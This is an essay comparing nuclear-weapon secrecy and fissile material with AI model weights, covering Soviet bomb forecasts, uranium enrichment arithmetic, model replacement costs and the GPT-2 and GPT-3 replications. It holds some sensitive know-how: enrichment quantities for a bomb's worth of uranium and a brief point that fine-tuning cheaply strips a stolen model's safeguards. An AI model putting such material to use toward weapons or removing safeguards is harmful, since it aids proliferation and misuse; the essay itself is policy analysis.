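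The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb became less accurate as its analysts studied the question. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that by July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date. They trusted pre-war geological surveys that showed little good uranium ore in the Soviet Union. Yet from late 1946 a source at a German chemical works had been reporting large shipments of very pure calcium to the Soviet Union. The only plausible use for so much calcium was making uranium metal, and the amounts suggested far more uranium than the surveys indicated, but the analysts kept relying on the surveys. They repeated the 1953 date five days before the Soviet test. *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (Burr) reports that they did so again three days before President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

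Many of the forecasters did not specify what they were predicting. "Five years" could mean five years until a working reactor, a test or a stockpile, and people who gave that estimate in 1945 were often still giving it in 1948.

### Designing a bomb from the library

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California tried to find out how much protection the secrecy of bomb designs still gave. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry that some unspecified "Nth" country would be the next to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has declassified about the project.

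Livermore asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a weapon with a militarily significant yield. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use only published sources, the laboratory's computers and other unclassified technical help. They communicated with the supervising committee in writing so that no one's expression could give them a hint. Livermore expected the work to take a year, but it took about three, with a final draft in December 1966 and a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. James Frank, the experienced weapon designer who edited the project's report, later told Dobson that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang". It would have been comparable to the one dropped on Hiroshima.

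The experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could produce a credible design without any secret information. Unlike the wartime scientists, the physicists knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of published research. They were also unusually able, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. Nobody built the bomb, so the claim that it would have worked rests on the judgement of Livermore's experts.

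The team assumed that their imaginary country would have the necessary plants and estimated what these would cost. Plutonium was the largest expense. A reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. A country could easily have three people work on a design for three years while it built these plants, so the secrecy of existing designs might not delay its first bomb at all.

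### The hydrogen bomb and *The Progressive*

The hydrogen bomb is a test of secrecy without successful theft. This much more powerful weapon uses a fission bomb to set off the fusion of light nuclei. Fuchs had passed on some early American ideas, but they proved misleading. The United States tested a full-scale device in November 1952, and Soviet scientists tested a bomb based on a similar principle three years later, in November 1955. Holloway found a letter from that month in which the scientists told Soviet leaders that they did not know whether the Americans had thought of the same principle. He takes this as evidence that the scientists had found it themselves, though American tests in the Pacific in 1954 had shown them that such a bomb was possible.

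The American government was still protecting the principle in 1979, when Howard Morland prepared an article about it for a magazine called *The Progressive*. He had worked from public information and interviews with scientists and government employees. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that American law treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen with no access to official documents. The government conceded that the individual pieces of information were public but argued that the danger came from combining them, and a judge blocked publication while the case continued. The government abandoned the case that September, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the magazine published the article in November.

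The injunction delayed the article by about half a year. By then the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France already had hydrogen bombs, so the injunction cannot have delayed any of them. It might have mattered to a country without one, but that country would first have needed a working fission bomb.

### Material and know-how

Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952, France in February 1960, China in October 1964, India in May 1974, Pakistan in May 1998 and North Korea in October 2006. These dates depend partly on when each government decided it wanted a bomb, so they are not a direct measure of how hard one is to build. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there have never been nearly that many.

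Muth argues that scarce material is the main reason, and that secrecy about basic designs achieves so little that governments should publish safe ones. He admits that few people agree with him. The Nth Country Experiment supports him on the difficulty of design, but it does not show that publishing designs would be harmless. A group with stolen material could spend months or years on design work, and a published plan would save it that time.

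Other historians and sociologists give more weight to skill. Frank told officials after the experiment that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer. The National Security Archive connects his remark with the work of the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who described weapon design as a craft learned through practice and from experienced colleagues. Some historical evidence supports this view. Britain needed seven years after the war to test its own bomb, even though British scientists had worked on the American one. Gordin notes that no country has ever built a bomb faster than the United States built the first, although every later country knew that it could be done.

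Skill and material are hard to separate, because producing the material takes great skill. Soviet engineers had the ore and the general method but could not at first make their plants work reliably. They had to shut down their first reactor and struggled for years with uranium enrichment. Groves considered the industrial experience needed to run such plants the real secret of the bomb.

If Fuchs and the others had not given the design to the Soviet Union, secrecy might have delayed the Soviet bomb by another one to three years. Most of the four-year delay that did occur came from finding uranium and learning to run the plants. Physical inputs limit large AI models in a similar way, and Klyman and Piliero (2024) make this point about training chips in *AI and the A-bomb*.

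## Enriched uranium and trained weights as stored work

Klyman and Piliero compare AI chips to uranium plants, and the comparison extends to what each produces. Bomb-grade uranium and trained weights are both expensive to make and small enough to carry, and people who took no part in making them can use them without repeating the work. Making enough bomb-grade uranium for one bomb takes more than six tonnes of natural uranium and months of enrichment, but the result would fit in a 1.5-litre bottle. The weights of a large model fit on a portable drive.

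Enriched uranium can be thought of as stored separation work, and trained weights as stored training compute. Both kinds of work can be measured in units, so it is possible to calculate how much work a thief would avoid by stealing the uranium or the weights.

### Separative work

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. The two are chemically identical but differ slightly in mass. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more, which pushes the heavier molecules outwards and leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so a plant connects hundreds or thousands in series, each passing its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back.

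Engineers measure uranium enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The physicist Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, explains that the number needed per kilogram of product depends only on the concentrations of uranium-235 in the raw material (the feed), the product and the waste (the tails), not on the technology. The standard formula gives each kilogram a value V(x) = (1 − 2x) ln((1 − x)/x), where x is the fraction of uranium-235. The separative work is the total value of the product and the tails, minus the value of the feed.

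A plant that leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its tails needs 232 kg of natural uranium to make one kilogram enriched to 93%, the concentration weapon designers are said to prefer. The product has a value of about 2 units, the tails 1,332 and the feed 1,132, so the enrichment takes 2 + 1,332 − 1,132 = 202 SWU.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which it cannot rule out somebody making a bomb, allowing for losses. For highly enriched uranium this is 25 kg of uranium-235, according to the glossary reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. At 93% enrichment, that much uranium-235 is contained in 26.9 kg of uranium, which takes about 5,400 SWU to produce at 202 SWU per kilogram.

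This is a small job for the nuclear industry. A modern commercial centrifuge does about 50 SWU a year, so 108 of them would finish in a year. Holdren puts the electricity at $10 to $15 per SWU, or less than $85,000 in total. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* lists a market price of $92 per SWU in March 2022, at which the job would cost about $500,000. No company would knowingly sell this service to a bomb-maker, and building a plant is far more expensive. A plant planned in Ohio was estimated to cost $3.5 billion, though it would have had 700 times the capacity needed to do this job in a year.

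### The same calculation for a model

A very large training run takes roughly 10²⁶ operations. If an Nvidia H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. That is 69 million chip-hours, or about 7,900 chips working for a year. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million.

The assumed speed is reasonable for a skilled developer. It is about 40% of the H100's rated speed, which Nvidia gives as just under 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and 30.8 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, or 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. Smaller teams may do worse. The Open-1B run achieved only about 3 × 10¹³, by the usual rule of six operations per weight for each token of text. Without the fivefold slowdown from making that run exactly reproducible, its chips would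 still have reached only 1.6 × 10¹⁴. A team working at that rate would pay two and a half times as much for 10²⁶ operations as the calculation assumes.

The price of $2 was about right in January 2026 but is now too low. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which draws on a survey of more than 100 companies that rent chips to or from others, reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By 16 October, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The run would cost $190 million at that rate, or $245 million at the median advertised price of $3.53.

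GPU rents are hard to predict. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of chips, but EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that H100 rents rose that same week.

These figures cover one successful run and leave out salaries, data, experiments and failed attempts, so they understate the cost of developing a model for the first time. Even so, the compute costs hundreds of times as much as the enrichment for a bomb. Enriched uranium is harder to obtain because nobody rents out centrifuges for making weapons, whereas a company with $190 million can rent chips.

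### Reactor fuel and pretrained models

Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5%, and producing that fuel takes 71% of the work needed to reach weapon-grade uranium, which is enriched to 93%. Each kilogram of reactor fuel takes 7.29 SWU to produce. Making one kilogram of weapon-grade uranium requires 19.7 kg of this fuel, which took 143.6 SWU to produce, and enriching it the rest of the way takes only another 58 SWU.

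Enrichment gets easier as it proceeds because less material is left to process. A tonne of natural uranium yields 120–130 kg of reactor fuel, which would yield 5.6 kg of weapon-grade metal. This is why inspectors watch civilian enrichment plants so closely.

Iran's stockpile shows how short the last stage of enrichment can be. Before the American strikes of June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which takes 97% of the work needed to reach 93%. Holdren calculates that Iran could in theory have turned this into 283 kg at 93% with 1,500 separative work units (SWU). Its centrifuges could do at least 60,000 SWU a year, so this would have taken about nine days. In May 2026 he thought public information was not enough to tell how much of the material Iran could still reach.

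Developers also train models in stages. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token, produces a base model. Further training, on sample answers and on rewards for correct ones, turns the base model into an assistant or a solver of hard problems. Someone who obtains a base model is in a similar position to a bomb-maker who starts with reactor fuel, but the share of work already done depends on how the developer divides compute between the stages. That share is 98% if later training uses 2% of the total compute, and half if pretraining and later training use equal amounts.

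The later stages of training have been growing. xAI's chart at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 showed about as much compute going into reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as into pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that every model that advanced the frontier in the year or so after September 2024 was a reasoning model, which learns in these later stages to work through a problem before answering. Stealing a base model would therefore probably save a smaller share of the work than it would have a few years ago.

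Klyman and Piliero point out, however, that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. Someone who steals a finished model therefore has almost no work left to do, even if its developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests.

### Copying, use and running costs

The most important difference is that weights can be copied. If someone steals 25 kg of uranium, the owner has 25 kg less, and nuclear inspection relies on noticing the loss. The IAEA sets a "detection time", the longest that should pass between a diversion of material and its discovery. U.S. law (22 U.S.C. § 6324) describes a stricter method, in which operators track the location and quantity of material almost continuously through frequent inventories and instruments inside the plant.

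Copying a weights file leaves the original in place, so a stocktake would find nothing wrong. The developer has to catch the copying as it happens, for example by noticing a large transfer of data out of its network. Moving nuclear fuel, centrifuges and scientists across a border is much easier to spot. Police who seize a drive of stolen weights cannot know how many copies remain, so the seizure may not end the theft as recovering stolen uranium would. Uranium is easier to steal gradually, however, because a thief can collect it a kilogram at a time over several years and every kilogram counts towards a bomb, whereas a tenth of a weights file is of little use without the rest.

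A bomb uses up its uranium, and a large power reactor needs about 20,000 kg of fresh fuel a year. Running a model leaves its weights unchanged but takes time on chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* puts the cost of running downloaded models on rented hardware at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens. At the higher figure, a thief could generate 400 trillion tokens before spending as much as the $140 million that training cost, although a model trained with 10²⁶ operations may well cost more to run than the ones Ornn priced.

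Ornn assumes the chips are never idle, which is unrealistic for most thieves. At October's rental prices, the twelve H100s that Llama 3.1 405B needs to run at its full input length cost about $33 an hour, or $24,000 a month, however little the thief uses them. A state or a criminal company could easily pay that, but an individual usually could not. By contrast, the bomb-maker still has to spend time turning the uranium into a weapon, and Holdren cites estimates of between a month and a year.

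### Replacement cost

Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a stockpile from 1950 has barely decayed. The work needed to replace it has not changed either. Producing a significant quantity from the same feed and tails still takes 5,400 SWU, though each SWU has become cheaper. The gaseous diffusion plants of the Cold War, which pushed uranium gas through porous barriers, used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU, compared with about 50 for modern centrifuges.

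In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, expected that the cost of acquiring nuclear weapons might fall by a factor of two to five over many years, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. The cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls much faster, because researchers keep finding ways to reach that level with fewer operations.

The replacement cost of a model is what it would cost today to train another with the same capability from scratch. If the model cost C₀ when new, and the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of r every year, then after t years the replacement cost is

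C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

Ho and colleagues estimate that r is about 6. A model that cost $140 million would then cost $23 million to replace after one year, $3.9 million after two and $650,000 after three. The stored compute loses half its value about every four and a half months.

To estimate r, Ho and colleagues first put 179 models on a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests). GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65. They then assumed that

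score = k × ln(training operations) + b

where k measures how much a model gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods behind it. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. The average was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the score. Among the best models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same score a year later with e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times less compute.

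The uncertainty is very large, mostly because of k. Ho and colleagues had three families of Meta models to work with. LLaMA and LLaMA 2 gave values for r of 5 and 4, while LLaMA 3.1 gave 20, for reasons they could not explain. Their full range runs from 1, meaning no fall, to 50. Their central estimate rises to 9 if they follow the models with the most efficient training methods instead of the most capable ones.

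An older estimate is much lower. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. The compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

The table shows how much the choice matters for a model that cost $140 million.

| Value of r | Basis | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
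|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers, 2012–2019 | $82 million | $48 million | $28 million |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | $23 million | $3.9 million | $650,000 |
| 9 | Ho and colleagues, most efficient methods | $16 million | $1.7 million | $190,000 |
| 50 | Ho and colleagues, top of their range | $2.8 million | $56,000 | $1,100 |

The bottom row is hard to believe, and the top row comes from a different kind of model. Without LLaMA 3.1, r is 4 or 5 and the cost after three years is between $1.1 million and $2.2 million. The true figure for language models is probably near that range or a little lower, but the estimate is too uncertain to plan around a precise date.

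The formula also assumes that the price of an operation stays the same. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the cost of reaching a given performance as the product of two trends, better algorithms and cheaper hardware. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy in AI chips doubled roughly every two years. If that trend had continued, replacement cost would fall by a factor of about 8.5 a year instead of 6.

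H100 rents, however, rose by about 60% between October 2025 and October 2026, based on a rough comparison of SemiAnalysis's contracts with the index of completed rentals. With r at 6, the cost of replacing a model would therefore have fallen by a factor of only 3.7.

### What a cheaper replacement can and cannot do

A replacement in this sense is a model that reaches the same overall score, but two models with the same score can have very different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted and worse on a test of interpreting images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The overall score therefore cannot show whether a cheap replacement is adequate for someone who needs one specific ability.

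Ho and colleagues also left out models trained by distillation, because the final training run accounts for only part of the compute behind them. An actor who can train on a stronger model's answers may therefore need even less compute than the formula predicts. The researchers also assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, but they did not have enough data to check this.

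Keeping training methods secret can also make the cost of matching a model fall more slowly for outsiders. The formula applies to people who know the best current methods, and developers increasingly keep those methods to themselves. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. If outsiders learned each improvement a year late, matching the model two years after its release would cost them $23 million, about six times the $3.9 million an insider would need.

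Falling replacement cost may make an old model less dangerous in some fields. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, by which a given performance gets cheaper, from a performance effect, by which the same money buys better performance. Large developers benefit from both, so they usually stay ahead and may be able to use newer models to defend against older ones. In cybersecurity, for instance, they could find and fix weaknesses before others exploit them. This works less well in fields that favour attackers. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even an excellent predictor of protein structures might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one.

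An old model can thus be cheap to replace and still cause serious harm. Withholding its weights no longer prevents people from getting its capability, because many could train a similar model themselves.

### Whether chips are the better counterpart

Governments that want to control AI the way they control nuclear weapons need to know which part of AI corresponds to fissile material. Klyman and Piliero argue that it is chips, because only a few countries make them and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Restrictions on chips can limit who trains advanced models. Klyman and Piliero think it is next to impossible to stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly.

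According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, though chips come closest. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of Nvidia chips into China despite American controls. Chinese firms have strong reasons to develop their own chips, and more efficient training reduces the number of chips needed. The article also argues that a country with even one crude nuclear weapon gains enormous influence, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. If models a little behind the best are good enough for most military and criminal purposes, restricting the best chips will not achieve much.

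The smuggling is weaker evidence than it looks, because nuclear controls are evaded too, and a control can slow a rival without stopping it, as the wartime effort to buy up the world's uranium did. Chip supply is also at least as concentrated as uranium enrichment. Four companies run nearly all of the world's commercial enrichment capacity, while one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on a single Dutch supplier, ASML, for critical machines.

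Enriched uranium is useful to inspectors because it stores the work of enrichment and cannot be copied. Trained weights also store work, but they can be copied. Chips are more like centrifuges than uranium because they do the work rather than store it, though they cannot be copied either. Chip controls can therefore make it harder to train a model, and harder to run a stolen one for many users at once, but they cannot account for a copy of the weights that has already leaked.

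Controls on trained weights also weaken as the compute needed to replace the weights falls. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes 7,900 H100s for a year. If the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of 6 each year (r = 6), doing so three years later would take about 37 H100s for a year, which would fit in five standard eight-chip servers. With r at 1.7, it would still take about 1,600, and a buyer of that many would be much easier to notice.

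## GPT-2 and GPT-3: published recipes and withheld weights

OpenAI published most of the recipe for GPT-2 in 2019 and for GPT-3 in 2020, but it withheld the weights of the best versions. Outsiders knew roughly how to reproduce the models but had to pay for the training compute themselves. Two master's students reproduced GPT-2 within about six months. Training GPT-3 cost almost 300 times as much, and outsiders took about two years to produce a comparable model and share its weights.

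### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It had trained the model on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion weights. On popular subjects such as Brexit, about half of the model's attempts were reasonable, and some stayed coherent for more than a page. It also made mistakes, such as describing fires that burned under water.

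OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2's method, a much smaller version of the model and the code to run it. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce abuse and spam. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the risks. OpenAI did not predict how much time this would provide, but it promised to discuss the policy again in six months.

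OpenAI then released the larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time. The full model came out on 5 November 2019, 264 days after the announcement. The table includes results from a survey by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University, who asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions.

| Weights | Released | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | Not reported |
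| 355 million | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August 2019 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | 6.91 |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's account of the experiment. During the delay, OpenAI gave four research groups early access to the larger versions, in some cases under a legal agreement that ruled out commercial use. Other developers copied the policy. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large versions of a similar model called Grover, and Hugging Face decided not to release some of its models.

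In August 2019 OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nobody had yet published a model of the full size, but Nvidia had trained a larger one, with 8.3 billion weights. Organisations with money and experience had therefore been able to replicate GPT-2 within six months of its announcement.

### Two student reproductions

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had never worked with this type of model or with TPUs, the Google chips on which he trained his replication of GPT-2. Google lent him the chips for free. He estimated that he worked about 200 hours, mostly in April and May 2019, and spent €600 to €800 of his own money on preparing the data and testing the code. The final run took about a week. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) announced that he would release the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave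 him a convincing reason not to.

OpenAI helped Leahy evaluate his model, which turned out to be much worse than GPT-2. The usual measure is perplexity, or how unsure a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. On LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.63 and Leahy's model 109.47. On two other tests, GPT-2 scored 18.67 and 36.51, while Leahy's model scored 43.79 and 202.29. In his *Addendum*, Leahy doubted that his model wrote even as well as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released on the first day.

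Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI and had followed its paper as closely as he could. But the paper left out how OpenAI had joined the documents and adjusted the size of the training steps, so he had to guess. He also switched to a different training algorithm because the usual one needed too much memory. He believed he had found the faults and could easily fix them. After talking with other researchers, he decided not to release the model, partly as a gesture of cooperation and partly because someone could have saved compute by using it as the starting point for a better one.

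Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, succeeded a couple of months later. They had no previous experience with language models. *OpenGPT-2* estimates that their training run used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google also provided. They rebuilt the training data the way OpenAI had built it, by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Their model had about the same perplexity as GPT-2 on most tests. They published the weights in August 2019, soon after OpenAI released the third version of GPT-2 and more than two months before it released the full model.

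Gokaslan and Cohen had a great advantage over Leahy because they started with a working program. The Grover team had published its training code while withholding its large models, and Gokaslan and Cohen had to change very little of the code. They tried several times to get missing details from the GPT-2 researchers, without success. Comparing the two projects suggests that small practical details of a recipe can matter a great deal, although with only two attempts, luck and skill may also explain the difference.

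OpenAI did not criticise either project. Solaiman and colleagues noted that the Brown students had published partly to prove that replication was feasible, and concluded that "security through obscurity" could no longer work for GPT-2 because motivated people could replicate it from the published description. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August. It explained that it had kept to its schedule to give the field one complete example of a staged release to learn from.

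The students' dataset remained in use after the argument ended. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported close to 500,000 downloads a month. OpenAI had kept its own dataset private, and the students' dataset gave the field a public substitute that anyone could train on.

### Whether the delay protected anyone

OpenAI looked for misuse throughout the nine months. It sorted potential abusers into amateurs with few resources, programmers who could build something like a spam generator, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. It watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. Some users talked about misusing GPT-2 after the publicity in February, but the talk had declined by mid-May, and those involved seemed to know little about machine learning. By November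 OpenAI had found no code or documentation for misuse and no actual cases of it. It admitted that it could not see what sophisticated criminals or states were doing, though it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

These findings cover only the versions people could download at the time, so they do not prove that the full model would have been harmless in February. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that GPT-2 could be misused. When they trained it further on writing from four extremist ideologies, it produced propaganda consistent with each. But the Cornell survey suggests that the full model would not have added much, since readers rated it only 0.19 points above the version OpenAI had released in August. Kreps and McCain also found that people tended to explain away mistakes in stories they thought plausible, so even the weaker versions could be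 convincing.

The delay was also supposed to give defenders time. In May OpenAI published about 250,000 samples from each version and setting, so that others could build detectors for machine-written text without the weights. Its own best detector recognised the full model's output with about 95% accuracy. If one post in a hundred were machine-written and the detector were right 95% of the time on both kinds, then out of 10,000 posts it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 written by humans. About five out of six flagged posts would therefore be human-written. OpenAI thought that a detector in everyday use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

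Commey argues that a head start gives defenders an exclusive advantage only if they finish deploying their protection before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. GPT-2's staged release did not meet this condition. OpenAI published its best detector on the same day as the full weights, and by then the Brown students' model had been available for more than two months.

Critics also argued that the delay had held back defenders. Gokaslan and colleagues called large language models the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, citing work by the Grover team. OpenAI's experiments weaken this argument. RoBERTa, a published model of a different type, made a better detector than a GPT-2 of the same size. Defenders did need text from the larger versions, because a detector trained only on the small version's output did badly on theirs, but OpenAI had already published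 such text.

Other critics thought there was nothing worth withholding. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported the day after the announcement that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively, seeing nothing special in the model and suspecting OpenAI of wanting media attention. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) found the research community still divided in August over whether the decision was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt. The online magazine The Gradient published both an appeal for release and a defence of the decision, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. The defence argued that fake material had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

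Looking back in 2024, Jack Clark, who helped write the original announcement, compared forecasting AI risks to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right (quoted in Willison, 2024). *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, a 2026 Interconnects essay, is more critical and argues that the fears about GPT-2 "came and went" because other bottlenecks limited the spread of misinformation.

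The delay probably protected very few people. Large organisations could train their own model, and after August anyone with suitable hardware could download the students' version. Before August, withholding the full model mainly affected amateurs who could use a download but not train a model, and OpenAI found little sign that they were seriously trying to misuse it. The best argument for the delay is that interest in misuse was highest just after the announcement, when the full model was out of reach, and had faded by the time the larger versions appeared.

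OpenAI may have had more influence on how other developers release their models. Staged release became a standard option, though it depends on keeping the weights secure until the full release. Stability AI tried something similar with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after it first offered access, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

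### The cost of a GPT-2 today

According to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, the company trained GPT-2 on 32 TPU chips for a week, which would have cost about $43,000 at the rental price of the time. The Brown students' estimate of $50,000 is close to this, so the cost had not fallen noticeably by the time they reproduced the model.

People sometimes say that GPT-2 can now be trained for $20. That figure comes from May 2024, when Karpathy reproduced the smallest version, with 124 million weights, in 90 minutes for that amount, as Willison noted at the time. The version that OpenAI withheld for nine months was 12 times larger.

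A better comparison is from 31 January 2026. In a post quoted by Willison, Karpathy reported that his program nanochat could now train a model in 3.04 hours that beat the full GPT-2, using one server with eight H100 chips, for about $73. The comparison used CORE, a combined score from 22 standard tests, so the new model is not necessarily better at every task. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 589 in seven years, halving about every nine months on average.

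This is much slower than the replacement-cost formula's central estimate, in which the compute needed to match a model falls by a factor of about 6 a year. At that rate, matching GPT-2 would have cost 15 cents by January 2026, compared with about $1,050 at a factor of 1.7 a year, the older estimate from image classifiers. The actual cost lies in between, but it also reflects cheaper and faster chips, which the formula leaves out, so the compute needed must have fallen by a factor of less than 2.5 a year.

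GPT-2 is only one model, but its cost was measured directly, unlike Ho and colleagues' figure of 6. Their figure describes the best models of each period, while Karpathy's mostly reflects better pretraining. The formula may therefore overstate how quickly small, basic models become cheaper to reproduce, even if it is accurate for the strongest ones.

The $73 also covers only one run of a program that Karpathy and others had already refined and published after years of work. Leahy's attempt suggests that someone starting from OpenAI's 2019 paper would have to spend much more on experiments.

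### GPT-3 and the models that matched it

The GPT-3 paper appeared in May 2020 and described a model with 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. It gave the architecture and the training settings, but OpenAI never released the weights. Instead, OpenAI sold access through an online service, monitored customers' use and banned some uses, such as targeted political messaging.

The most detailed account of what happened next is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier. He traced nine models, including GPT-3, through published documents and contacted about 30 people, roughly half of whom had worked on large language models. Many of his estimates could be off by a factor of several, so he usually gives a range that he thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

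| Step | Model | Date | Months after the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| First better model, kept private | Gopher, DeepMind | December 2020 | 7 |
| First deliberate copy, weights for approved researchers | OPT-175B, Meta | May 2022 | 23 |
| Similar model that anyone could download | BLOOM, an international project called BigScience | July 2022 | About 25 |
| Probably better model, weights on application | GLM-130B, Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI | August 2022 | About 26 |

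DeepMind's success did not give outsiders access to its model's weights. Cottier found nine comparable models that developers produced before OPT-175B without deliberately copying GPT-3, and none of the developers gave outsiders broad access to the weights. Hundreds or thousands of researchers could apply for OPT-175B, but the general public had to wait for BLOOM.

Whether OPT-175B matched GPT-3 is debatable. Cottier counted it as a success because its accuracy was only about 2% lower on average across 14 tests. Readers objected that people who had used both models found OPT-175B much worse in practice. Cottier agreed they had a point and wrote that he probably would not call it a successful replication if he were starting again. He was also 90% confident that, as of 15 November 2022, nobody could freely download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. By that stricter standard,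 the delay was more than 29 months.

### What slowed the others down

Money was the main obstacle to reproducing GPT-3. Cottier estimates that its final training run cost $12 million (range $5 million to $33 million) and that failed runs and experiments brought the total to about $49 million. Two years later, Meta spent about $1.7 million on the final run for OPT-175B and $6 million in total. OPT-175B's core team had 11 people, compared with 25 for GPT-3.

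The cost of the final training run fell sevenfold in two years, or by a factor of about 2.7 a year, close to the rate for GPT-2. Most of the saving came from newer Nvidia chips, which could be up to six times as efficient as those used for GPT-3.

A discovery that DeepMind published in March 2022 would have made the copy cheaper still. DeepMind showed that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. Training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, at six operations per weight for each token. Cottier calculates from DeepMind's results that a model with 15 billion weights trained on 1.17 trillion tokens would match GPT-3 with about 1.05 × 10²³ operations, a third as many. If Meta had cut its costs in the same proportion, the estimated price of a GPT-3 would have fallen over this short period by a factor of about 4.6 a year instead of 2.7.

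Expertise was the second obstacle. Cottier thinks that a team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion weights or more, including skill in debugging very large training runs. Labour cost only about one-sixteenth as much as compute in a typical project, but few people had the right experience. Data was a smaller problem, because collecting the raw text for GPT-3 would have cost about $660,000.

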